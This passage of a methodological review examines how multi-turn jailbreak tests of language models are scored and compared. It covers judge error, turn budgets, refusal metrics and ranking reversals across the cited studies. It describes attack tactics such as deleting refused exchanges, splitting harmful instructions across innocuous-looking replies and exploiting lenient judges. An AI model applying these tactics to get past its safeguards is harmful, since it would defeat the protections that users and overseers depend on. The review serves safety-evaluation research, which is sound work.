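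Their comparison also doesn't control for comprehension. The prompts disguised their subject, and the models often didn't understand them. GPT-4 understood 77% of the single messages and 59% of the divided ones, while Claude 3 Sonnet understood 72% of the single messages and 83% of the divided ones. A model can't fulfil a request it doesn't understand, so part of the difference between the two forms comes from comprehension rather than safety training.

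In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) merged 537 conversations by human attackers into single messages, using three different layouts. Individually, the layouts did better than the original conversations in six of twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. The best of the three layouts did better on all four targets, by 3.6 to 17.5 points. But that comparison gives the single messages three attempts against one, so much of their apparent advantage comes from the extra attempts.

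Merging the messages also removes the target's intermediate replies, including any refusals. The human attackers wrote their later messages in response to a different model, so the conversation may have been less effective when replayed against a new target. Ha and colleagues ran each target only once.

Song and colleagues found a much larger advantage for multi-turn conversations, which grew with the number of turns. They used the same harmful goals for both forms, but one system wrote the single messages and others wrote the conversations. They also kept only the conversations that succeeded against a group of models, and didn't filter the single messages in this way. They report gains of up to 44.8% for six-turn conversations in the five categories where single messages had done worst. Because those categories were chosen for their poor results, some improvement was likely in any second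 measurement.

These three comparisons don't support a general advantage for either form. In the two that kept the wording nearly the same, average differences were small or inconsistent once each form had one attempt. But both used fixed scripts, which can't exploit what the target has just said.

### Changing or removing the history

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive attacker with and without the conversation history. Their framework allowed seven turns, with up to three retries, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct received the judge's top harm score on 94% of 100 goals. When they removed the history, so that the target received each message separately, the rate fell by 25.5 points, more than for any other component they removed.

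That is good evidence that the conversation contributed. But the attack still succeeded on nearly 70% of the goals when the target had no conversation history. For this attacker and this fairly old, small model, most of the successes didn't depend on accumulated context.

However, the software in this framework edited the conversation history. When the target refused, the software replaced the refusal with a harmless stand-in, so the refusal never appeared in the target's context. The 25.5 points therefore measure the effect of an edited history. Turning off retries lowered the rate by 19.7 points, but that change both removed the extra attempts and left refusals in the conversation. The drop is consistent with both explanations, because deleting a refused exchange gives the attacker another attempt and also makes the context more favorable to the attack.

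Li and colleagues also ran a test in which extra attempts played no part. They kept the final message fixed and changed only what came before it. Shuffling the earlier material, shortening it, or inserting a refusal made the target less compliant. Because the final message stayed the same, the difference must come from the history or from chance. However, compliance did not always rise with more history. Keeping only the last two parts of the history produced less compliance than keeping only the last one.

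If the original histories came from attacks that had already succeeded, some decline was likely even without any alteration, because a lucky success doesn't always repeat. Rerunning the unaltered histories several times would show how much decline to expect from luck alone.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, asked how much of a successful conversation the attack still needs once the attacker has found the right messages. They took the attacker's last few messages from a finished attack, sent them in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies. They call the shortest such sequence that regains the original score the effective horizon. Formally, for an attack that reached score v_j at turn j,

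H = the smallest k for which the last k messages score at least v_j − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In one five-turn attack, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5 and the last two together scored 5, so H was 2.

In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the conversation, so about half the history was unnecessary for repeating the result. Wei and colleagues add that the early turns may still have helped the attacker find the later messages. If so, what the attacker learned from those turns mattered more than the target's memory of them.

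The 51% needs some caution, because each conversation got several replays and the measure keeps the shortest one that worked. If the history made no difference and every replay, of any length, had a 20% chance of regaining the score, the shortest successful replay of a five-turn attack would still average about 2.6 messages, or 51% of the attack's length. But about a third of the attacks would then have no successful replay, so the share that fail at every length is as informative as the average. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the replays would make the estimates more robust.

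They also continued failed attacks on six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the same number of added turns, the attacks generally succeeded more often with a shortened history than with the full one. A longer conversation can evidently make an attack less likely to succeed, perhaps because it contains refusals or has strayed from the attacker's goal.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

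A controlled test would give every condition the same number of interactions and vary only who can see the history. Three conditions are enough to distinguish between the main explanations.

| Condition | What the target sees | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | all earlier turns | all earlier turns |
| Erased history | the newest message only | all earlier attempts |
| Blind repetition | the newest message only | the goal only |

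Each condition would have, say, ten interactions per goal, with the same attacker, target, temperature and judge. The harness would keep refused exchanges in the first condition, since deleting them would erase part of the history whose effect the test is meant to measure. The judge would score every reply against the goal without seeing the rest of the conversation, so that it treats all three conditions alike.

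Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) is 10% after one attempt. After ten attempts, it is 25% with blind repetition, 35% when the attacker adapts to earlier replies but the target's history is erased, and 45% in a full conversation. Of the 35-point rise, 15 points come from repetition, 10 from the attacker's adaptation and 10 from having the earlier turns in the target's context. If only repetition mattered, all three conditions would end at about the same rate. If only the target's context mattered, the rate would rise in the conversation and stay near 10% in the other two conditions.

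The messages are the hardest part to get right. A message written for the middle of a conversation may make no sense on its own, and the target's confusion would then look like resistance. The attacker in the second condition should therefore be told that the target can't see earlier messages, so that it can write each one to stand alone. But then the wording differs between the conditions. A tester could also run a version that sends the exact messages from the first condition, each in a new conversation. This would keep the wording the same, but some replies would be confused. If both versions of the second condition gave similar results, neither problem could be very serious.

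Parts of this design already exist. In a study by He and colleagues, single-message methods got roughly as many calls to the target as five-turn methods, but different attackers wrote the messages. Novikova and colleagues fixed the number of calls per run and varied whether the attacker kept a record of its rejected messages, which tests the effect of the attacker's memory. The history-removal test by Li and colleagues is closest to the comparison between the first two conditions, but it used edited refusals.

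*A-ProS* (2026), a study of programming, provides a model for the comparison. The models had one initial attempt at each coding problem and three more after feedback. In one condition they kept the full conversation, and in the other the software cleared it before each new attempt. The problems, models, temperature and number of attempts were the same in both conditions. The pairing of GPT-5 with DeepSeek solved 40.4% of the problems after four attempts with the history and 29.8% without it.

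Even without history, the success rate had risen from 21.3% on the first attempt. If first attempts succeeded equally often in both conditions, as they should have, about 8 points of the overall rise occurred without retained history, and keeping the history added about 11. The split could be quite different in a safety test, because coding models benefit from having their earlier errors in context, whereas a target with its earlier refusals in context may refuse again.

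A safety version would need more data than most published tests collect. With 159 goals and one run per goal, the difference between success rates of 40% and 30% has a standard error of about five points if the two sets of results are independent. A true ten-point effect of the conversation would be only about twice that standard error. Using the same goals in every condition and running each goal several times would both help, and the repeated runs would also show how much the goals differ in difficulty.

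## How does the scoring of a conversation change the effect of its length?

A six-turn conversation contains six replies, but testers calculate the attack success rate (ASR) from one verdict per goal. They mostly use one of three rules to reach that verdict. Under the any-reply rule, a conversation is a success if the judge finds at least one harmful reply. Under the final-reply rule, the judge scores only the last reply. Under the whole-conversation rule, the judge reads the full transcript and gives a single verdict. For the same set of conversations, the ASR can rise with length under one rule and fall under another.

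### One transcript, three results

Suppose an attacker wants a complete set of instructions for something harmful. The table goes through an invented conversation turn by turn and gives the verdict each rule would produce if the test stopped there.

| Turn budget | The target's newest reply | Any reply | Final reply | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | general background | no | no | no |
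| 2 | a refusal | no | no | no |
| 3 | half of the instructions, useless alone | no | no | no |
| 4 | the other half, also useless alone | no | no | yes |
| 5 | the complete instructions | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | a refusal | yes | no | yes |

If a test counts a conversation as harmful when any reply is harmful, the harm rate can't fall as turns are added, because a later refusal doesn't cancel an earlier harmful reply. If the test scores only the final reply, the rate can rise or fall. If a judge scores the whole conversation, a harmful verdict will usually stand as the conversation continues, because the harmful text is still in the transcript. But the judge scores each longer transcript from scratch and could give more weight to a refusal at the end.

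The any-reply and final-reply rules give the same result if the harness stops each conversation at the first success and the same judge scores it, because the successful reply is then the last one. They differ when conversations run to a fixed length, or when one judge decides when to stop and another does the scoring. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng and colleagues found that 3.7% to 37.5% of conversations with a harmful reply, depending on the attacker, the judge and the set of goals, ended on a reply that the judge did not count as harmful.

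They still prefer to score only the final reply, because counting any harmful reply gives a multi-turn attacker several chances and a single-message attacker only one. This is a good reason when comparing attackers, but a weaker one when measuring what harmful content a target produces, because the user has already read the harmful reply even if the final one is harmless.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models using a form of the any-reply rule, scoring each conversation by its most harmful reply. The simulated users had innocent aims but opened with a question that looked harmful. For every model, the share of conversations with a reply scoring at least 4 out of 5 for harm was higher after the users explained themselves than at the first turn alone, by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. But the highest score in a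 conversation can't be lower than the score of the first reply, so the comparison could not have shown a decrease.

The study also included conversations of the same lengths in which users only pushed back, rephrased the question or made small talk. Averaged over the 14 models, the highest harm score rose by about 1.5 points when users explained themselves and by about 0.65 when they didn't. A little under half of the rise therefore appeared with only more replies and some pressure.

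*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in crisis, compared the any-reply and final-reply rules. Its criteria describe good replies instead of harmful ones, but the rules work the same way. Under the any-reply rule, another 13.5% of the criteria counted as met, and agreement with clinicians fell from 91.2% to 83.2%. The clinicians were told to grade the final reply, so the drop doesn't show that the final-reply rule is the right one.

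More worryingly, the clinicians agreed far less when they labeled the same conversations turn by turn. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.64 for final replies and 0.03 for individual turns. Judging whether a reply helps an attacker may well be easier than judging the quality of crisis support, but a turn-by-turn harm curve depends on judgments of individual turns.

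*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) records failures, including safety violations, at each turn and then scores the whole conversation. The overall score is a weighted sum of several qualities, so good planning could make up for a safety failure with some weights and pass marks.

### How judge errors build up

Under the any-reply rule, each extra turn also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a target never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. If the errors are independent, the repeated-attempts formula gives the chance of at least one false success in T turns as 1 − 0.98^T. This is 18% for ten turns and 33% for twenty, so a safe target would seem less safe in a longer test.

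False flags inflate the measured success rate most for the safest targets, because a false flag changes the result only when the attack has otherwise failed. If the judge catches every real success, a true rate of 5% would appear as 22% with a ten-turn budget, and a true rate of 60% would appear as 67%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula for a single verdict:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

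where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two targets both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each. Under the any-reply rule, the false-positive rate for a whole conversation also grows with T, so a difference between two targets that is small at one turn can be large at ten.

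Under the final-reply and whole-conversation rules, the judge gives only one verdict per conversation, so errors don't accumulate in the same way. That advantage disappears if the harness uses the same judge to decide when to stop. The conversation then ends on the first reply the judge flags, and scoring only that reply repeats any mistake the judge made in flagging it.

Errors in a real test are unlikely to be independent. Replies in one conversation share a subject and a style, so a judge that misreads one is likely to misread the next. If all the errors fell in a fifth of the conversations, at 10% per reply, the average error rate across all replies would still be 2%, but the false-success rate would be 13% after ten turns and 18% after twenty. Other effects raise the rate. Later replies tend to be closer to the harmful subject and so harder to judge. An attacker that sees the verdicts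 may also learn to elicit replies that the judge misreads, even if the target becomes no more harmful.

### How much a second check helps

A second judge can reduce false successes by checking every flagged reply before it is counted. This adds little work, since most replies are never flagged, but how much it helps depends on whether the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first. The table gives the chance of a false success with one judge that has a 2% error rate, and with an added second judge that clears either 90% or 40% of the false flags.

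| Turns | One judge | Second check clears 90% | Second check clears 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 11% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% | 21% |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that automated judges may be closer to the last column. It compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from single-message attacks and found them only slightly more accurate than chance. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so the result is little evidence of how well judges handle plain refusals, which are much easier to recognise. But a second check only has to sort flagged replies.

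Agreement among the four judges did not reliably mean that they were right, either. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of replies overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been about the same in both cases.

Asking the same judge twice removes only random errors, because a judge that consistently misjudges a reply will make the same mistake both times. When Feng and colleagues had two GPT-4o judges rescore replies they had already accepted as successes, the judges accepted them again 82.8% and 92.0% of the time.

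People make a better second check, though not a perfect one. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for safety tests with text, images and sound, compared its judge, GPT-5.2, with human labels. The judge was an estimated 98% accurate at separating full compliance from everything else, but people agreed with only 58% of its "full compliance" verdicts. Both figures can be true because full compliance is rare, so a small error rate across the many other replies produces a large share of those verdicts. Most of the uncertainty was between full and partial compliance, where people often disagreed with each other too.

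The reported success rate depends heavily on whether partial compliance counts as a success. In ten-turn tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one attack method, Wang and colleagues found a success rate of 13% when they counted only full compliance and 49% when they also counted partial compliance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 58% chance of being right, independently of the others, two flags give an 82% chance that at least one is. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most successful runs contained several harmful replies. Repetition is thus most misleading when a success rests on a single flag, and stopping at the first flag makes it impossible to tell whether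 there would have been more.

### When three judges have to agree

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects multi-turn results. They ran each of their five attack methods with its own judge and up to 50 interactions, then rescored the finished conversations, counting a success only if three different judges all agreed. The table gives the success rates on GPT-5.

| Method | Its own judge | All three judges |
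|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% |

FITD's rate went from nearly three times Crescendo's to well below it. Across all four targets, FITD's rate fell by 59 to 69 points and Crescendo's by 5 to 9. The rates for FITD and CoA, the two methods with the more lenient judges, fell the most on every target. When Zhang and colleagues also cut the budget to 10 interactions, no method exceeded 25.2% on GPT-5.

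The stricter rates may be too low. If each judge independently recognised 90% of real successes, all three would agree on only 73% of them. A lenient judge may also have ended some conversations on a reply that the others consider incomplete, before the attack could use its remaining turns. For FITD and CoA, the second column may therefore understate what the methods could achieve if a stricter judge decided when to stop. Even so, a fall from 71.1% to 12.0% is hard to explain unless FITD's own judge was much too lenient.

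A lenient judge also records success earlier, so ASR(T) rises faster and flattens sooner, even if the target's replies are the same.

### Refusal rates

The refusal rate can fall without the harm rate rising, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. Testers also use "refusal rate" for at least three measures, which can move in different directions as T grows. Suppose that in 100 conversations the target refuses 30, 20, 10, 10 and 5 times at turns one to five, and that 50 of the conversations contain at least one refusal.

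| Measure | One turn | Five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals as a share of all replies | 30% | 15% |
| Conversations with any refusal | 30% | 50% |
| Conversations that end in a refusal | 30% | 5% |

The share of conversations with any refusal can't fall as turns are added, for the same reason that the any-reply harm rate can't. The other two measures can rise or fall. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) ran 30 harmless scenarios for 20 turns each and measured refusals as a share of all replies up to each turn. This running average rose as the conversations went on, so the refusal rate at the latest turns was higher than the average.

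Studies of agents often count only how a run ends. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the share of runs that end in a refusal with the refusal rate after a single message, although its two tests also differ in prompts and tools. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, uses two definitions of refusal. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it counts failed runs whose last reply is a refusal. For BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, it counts a refusal anywhere in the transcript, so a run that scores points can also count as a refusal.

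Stopping rules also affect these figures. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether models encourage emotional dependence, the simulated user can end the conversation when the target model resists so firmly that continuing would be implausible. The harness records this as a separate outcome. Raising the turn limit can't change the result of those conversations, even if the target might have given way later.

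Backtracking can remove refusals from the reported figures. If a harness deletes six refused exchanges and keeps ten others, the saved conversation has a refusal rate of 0%, although the target refused 6 of 16 times, or 37.5%. *MUSE* records which turns the attacker retried, so a tester can calculate the rate with the deleted refusals included. But its summary labels each run by the most compliant reply in it, and 0.0% of Crescendo runs were labelled as direct refusals. The targets may still have refused many times in those runs, since a single softer reply is enough to change the label. When the same goals were sent as single text messages, the six targets refused, directly or indirectly, between 92% and 99% of the time.

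There is also no settled definition of a single refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate for GPT-5 mini of 32.8% from a search for stock refusal phrases, but 20.9% from two judges. The search counted too many refusals because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search counted too few, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%. On one set of harmless prompts, nearly three quarters of Opus 5's apparent refusals came from the provider's separate filter rather than the model. Testers should count filter blocks separately if they want to measure how the model changes over a conversation.

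### Drift and harm spread over several replies

In a long conversation, the subject may shift gradually until the target gives a harmful reply that no longer answers the attacker's original goal. Feng, Liu and colleagues call this intent drift in *SEMA*, and their scoring combines how well a reply matches the original goal, how harmful it is, and how detailed it is.

A judge that looks only for harmful content will count a harmful reply on a different subject as a success, while a judge that compares the reply with the original goal will not. More turns leave more room for drift, so the gap between the two judges' success rates probably widens as conversations get longer. Such a reply is still a safety failure, so it is fairest to record it separately rather than count it towards the success rate for the original goal.

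Harm can also build up over several replies that each look mild, as in the third and fourth turns of the invented transcript. The judge in *MUSE* receives the goal and the newest reply but none of the earlier turns, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss such harm. A judge that scores each reply separately then undercounts harm, and the undercount may grow as the conversation gets longer. The build-up of false flags has the opposite effect, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

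The judge could read the whole transcript, but would then have to notice that separate passages fit together. Zheng and colleagues measure useful information more systematically. They break a good answer into about 18 items, check every reply for each one, and count each item once if it appears anywhere in the conversation. Testers could do the same for harmful answers. If three replies supplied three, two and three items from a list of ten, with no repeats, no reply would contain more than 30% of the answer, but the attacker would have 80% of it.

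As with the any-reply rate, the total under this method can only rise with T, and false matches would build up across turns. The tester also has to decide how many items make a conversation harmful. A list that weights every item equally would miss cases where one missing step makes the rest useless.

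## Do single-turn and multi-turn tests rank models in the same order?

Single-turn and multi-turn tests often rank models in different orders. Some models that are among the safest when the attacker can send only one message rank much lower when the attacker can continue the conversation, and a few rank higher. But the largest reversals come from comparing tests that differ in more than the number of turns. When both results come from the same conversations, the order changes much less.

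### Human testers in 2024

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced human testers to attack four defences, each applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench goals, working separately with 30 minutes each and no limit on turns. For comparison, six automated attacks had one turn per goal. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

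| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYGNET | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |

The study became known for finding that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit attack success rates in automated tests. This was true of CYGNET and LAT, but human attackers succeeded somewhat less often against RR, and automated attacks already worked well against DERTA.

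CYGNET ranked first against automated attacks but second, behind RR, against human attackers. Its automated results came from its developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human results. The other three defences ranked in the same order in both tests. RR and LAT were 0.4 points apart in the automated test, a difference of one goal out of 240, and 24 points apart in the human test.

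More than nine in ten of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so the extra turns probably helped. But the testers were people rather than programs, and they had a time limit rather than a step limit. The study is good evidence that the automated tests made these defences look too strong, but only weak evidence of how much of the difference came from the number of turns.

### Cisco's study of 15 proprietary models

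The largest paired comparison comes from Cisco, a networking and security company. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, each with 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, for totals of 30,090 and 6,986. The table lists nine of the models, from lowest to highest single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
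|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

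The clearest reversal is between GPT-5.4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In the single-turn test, Nova 2 Lite failed about twelve times as often as GPT-5.4. In the multi-turn test, it failed about a third as often as GPT-5.4 and had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because the margin of error on each multi-turn rate is only a few points.

Six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 11% and 14%. The margins of error were about three points either way, so the order of these six models means very little.

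Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the single-turn and multi-turn results is roughly 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Two of the single-turn rates used in this calculation come from Cisco's public leaderboard. Leaving out Nova 2 Lite, which ranks very differently in the two tests, raises the correlation to between 0.6 and 0.7, so the rankings of the other models are moderately similar.

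Grok 4.1 Fast provides the cleanest comparison in the study because only the reasoning setting changed, while the model, prompts and harness stayed the same. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, lowered the single-turn rate by 10 points and the multi-turn rate by 45. Reasoning improved Grok's results on both tests, so the order didn't change, but a customer who saw only the single-turn results would have badly underestimated how much the setting matters.

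*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, found a similar mixture. It reported multi-turn attack success rates from 25.86% to 92.78% and described them as two to ten times the single-turn rates, though its table gives ratios from 1.7 to 8.5. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.6. Mistral Large-2 was the weakest model on both, while Google's Gemma-3-1B moved from fifth most resistant on the single-turn test to most resistant on the multi-turn test.

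Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on alignment. Another possibility is that Gemma-3-1B, by far the smallest model in the group, was less able to follow a long conversation or to write a harmful answer good enough to count as a success. A safe model and an incapable one can get the same result on a test that records only success or failure.

### How two curves can cross

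A ranking can reverse even if both models face exactly the same attacks. Suppose that model A refuses nearly every direct request but has a 4% chance of giving way on any goal at each turn. Model B has a blind spot: it gives way at once on 15% of goals, but on the rest it has only a 0.5% chance of giving way at each later turn. Then

ASR_A(T) = 1 − 0.96^T

ASR_B(T) = 1 − 0.85 × 0.995^(T−1).

| Turn budget | Model A | Model B |
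|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 18.7% |

Model A fails about a quarter as often as model B in a one-turn test, but in a ten-turn test B fails a little over half as often as A. A buyer would therefore choose a different model depending on which test they used. The two failure rates cross between the fourth and fifth turns, so a five-turn test would probably find no clear difference.

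Which result the buyer should use depends on the product. A chatbot allows long conversations, so the ten-turn figures are more relevant. Even a tool that accepts one message and returns one answer usually lets users submit another message, so the one-turn figures may not be enough.

The two models also need different fixes. Model B's developer could find most of its failures with single-message tests and train against them, but the same tests would find very few failures to train on in model A.

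### Why Cisco's gap is not a pure effect of turns

Cisco's results for the Nova models can't come from curves like these, which only rise as turns are added. Nova Lite's failure rate was 63.61% in the single-turn test but 28.87% in the multi-turn test. If each multi-turn attack had opened with one of the single-turn prompts, Nova Lite would have failed at least as often as before, apart from chance. The two tests must therefore have differed in the content of the requests, the way they were made, or the scoring of the replies.

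Conley and Chang describe the single-turn prompts as a curated bank that deliberately includes prompts with high success rates. Many are jailbreaks written in advance to get past refusals. A multi-turn attacker writes its own messages as it goes and often starts mildly. Nova Lite may be unusually weak against prewritten jailbreaks and about average against an improvising attacker. That would be a real difference between models, but it would be due more to the type of attack than to the number of turns.

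Cisco writes in its summary of the study that every model faced "the same prompt banks". This makes comparisons between models fair within each test, but the single-turn and multi-turn tests may still have had different content.

A different mix of subjects could raise or lower a model's average by many points, even with the same number of turns. Across all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the subject was murder and 4% when it was bomb threats. Each model faced only about five attacks on a typical subject, so there is too little data to tell whether GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would still swap ranks if the subjects matched.

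The report on the study also doesn't state a turn budget. Conversations in the earlier study averaged five to ten turns, but Cisco may have changed its attacker since then. GPT-5.4's 24.68% is therefore ASR(T) for an unknown T, and another laboratory couldn't reproduce the test from the published description.

Conley and Chang also don't define an "attack". They count 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. Most likely, an attack is one strategy tried against one harmful goal, and a conversation groups all the attacks on that goal. This is consistent with the earlier study, which tried five strategies on each of 96 goals, because 1,456 conversations across 15 models is about 97 per model. If so, the multi-turn rate averages over strategies, and the share of goals on which at least one strategy worked would be higher than that rate.

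If an attack is instead a single message within a conversation, GPT-5.4's 24.68% would be a rate per turn. With 4.8 independent turns per conversation, about 74% of conversations would then contain a success. Conley and Chang describe an attack as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which favours the first reading, but readers shouldn't have to infer the denominator of a headline figure.

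Cisco has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI Defense, a product that tests and protects AI systems. Its summary concludes that protection has to move outside the model, where such products operate. In November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that the product would also use a model from Anthropic, one of the developers that Cisco ranks. Cisco's interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and it is a smaller problem than the missing turn budget and the undefined attacks, but it is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the test.

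### Rankings from the same conversations

A better comparison takes the single-turn and multi-turn results from the same conversations. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) gave eight models the same 500 three-turn dialogues. In each one, a user with a serious medical problem says they intend to treat it themselves and asks which medicine to take, then asks twice more in other ways. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, and there were no retries after refusals. GPT-4o judged a reply unsafe if it gave guidance the user could act on, and its judgments matched those of two physicians on 94% of the replies they checked.

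The first column of results is in effect ASR(1), and the second is ASR(3).

| Model | Unsafe first reply | Any unsafe reply in three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% |

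The first four models rank the same in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Three of the 28 pairs change order, and the rank correlation is 0.88, compared with roughly 0.5 in Cisco's larger study. The most striking change is between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini's first replies were unsafe less than half as often as Llama's, but after three turns Gemini had failed in nearly every dialogue and Llama in nine out of ten.

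Some agreement between the columns is automatic, because an unsafe first reply counts in both. But this overlap doesn't explain the result, since ranking the models by only their second replies or only their third gives the same order as the three-turn column.

Jamil and Schmitt themselves compare the first-reply rates with how often dialogues that had a safe first reply later became unsafe. In that comparison, four pairs of models change order and the correlation is 0.81. The comparison is narrower because each model's later rate covers only the dialogues in which its first reply was safe, and that set differs between models.

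The gaps between models' scores changed more than their order did from single-turn to multi-turn tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were 0.4 percentage points apart on the first reply, a difference of two dialogues out of 500, and more than 15 points apart after three turns. The gap between RR and LAT widened similarly in the Scale AI study. A single-turn test can therefore rank two models correctly but miss most of the difference between them.

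These dialogues are short, though, and the user never adapts. An attacker that adjusted to each model's refusals over ten turns might produce more reversals. The subject, medication advice, is also narrow. Grok 4.3 came first on it, while Grok 4.1 Fast was among the weakest models in Cisco's multi-turn test. Because these are different versions tested on different kinds of harm, neither result is good evidence of how Grok models perform in general.

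*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, used an adaptive attacker and changed only how many of its rounds counted, keeping the scenarios, models and scoring the same. Each of the 21 scenarios tested whether an attacker could manipulate an AI agent. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the first message counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

The one-message results barely rank the models, because every model is at 0% or 1%. The 15-round results separate some of them. But the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so the turn budget was 1 throughout, and the rates rose because the attacker had more attempts and could learn from them.

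### Tests of the same length also disagree

Two multi-turn tests can rank the same models differently, so a different ranking on a single-turn test may not be due to the number of turns. Miah and colleagues ran three small open models through seven multi-turn tests before applying their own defence. Gemma-3-1B was the safest on three tests, Qwen-3.5-9B on three and Llama-3.1-8B on one. On one test, attacks on Qwen succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 43% and 63% for the other two models. On another, they succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 51% and 56%.

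The two single-turn tests also ranked the models differently. Llama had the highest rate on one, at 18.6%, and the lowest on the other, at 2.5%. A buyer who compared one single-turn test with one multi-turn test could easily have found a reversal and attributed it to the number of turns, even though switching from one single-turn test to the other would also have reversed the order.

Jain and colleagues found the same thing within one benchmark. The overall attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were too close to separate, at 8.3% and 11.1%. Yet in one scenario the attack succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Kendall's W, which measures how well the rankings from different scenarios matched, was 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

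This makes moderate correlations hard to interpret. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models used by teenagers, reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between its single-turn and multi-turn parts. GLM-4-32B moved from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from third to eighth. The benchmark groups its single-turn items by risk and its multi-turn items by how the conversation develops, so differences in content probably explain some of the movement. Splitting the single-turn items in half and ranking the models on each half would show how much rankings differ even when the number of turns stays the same.

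### Combined scores and newer models

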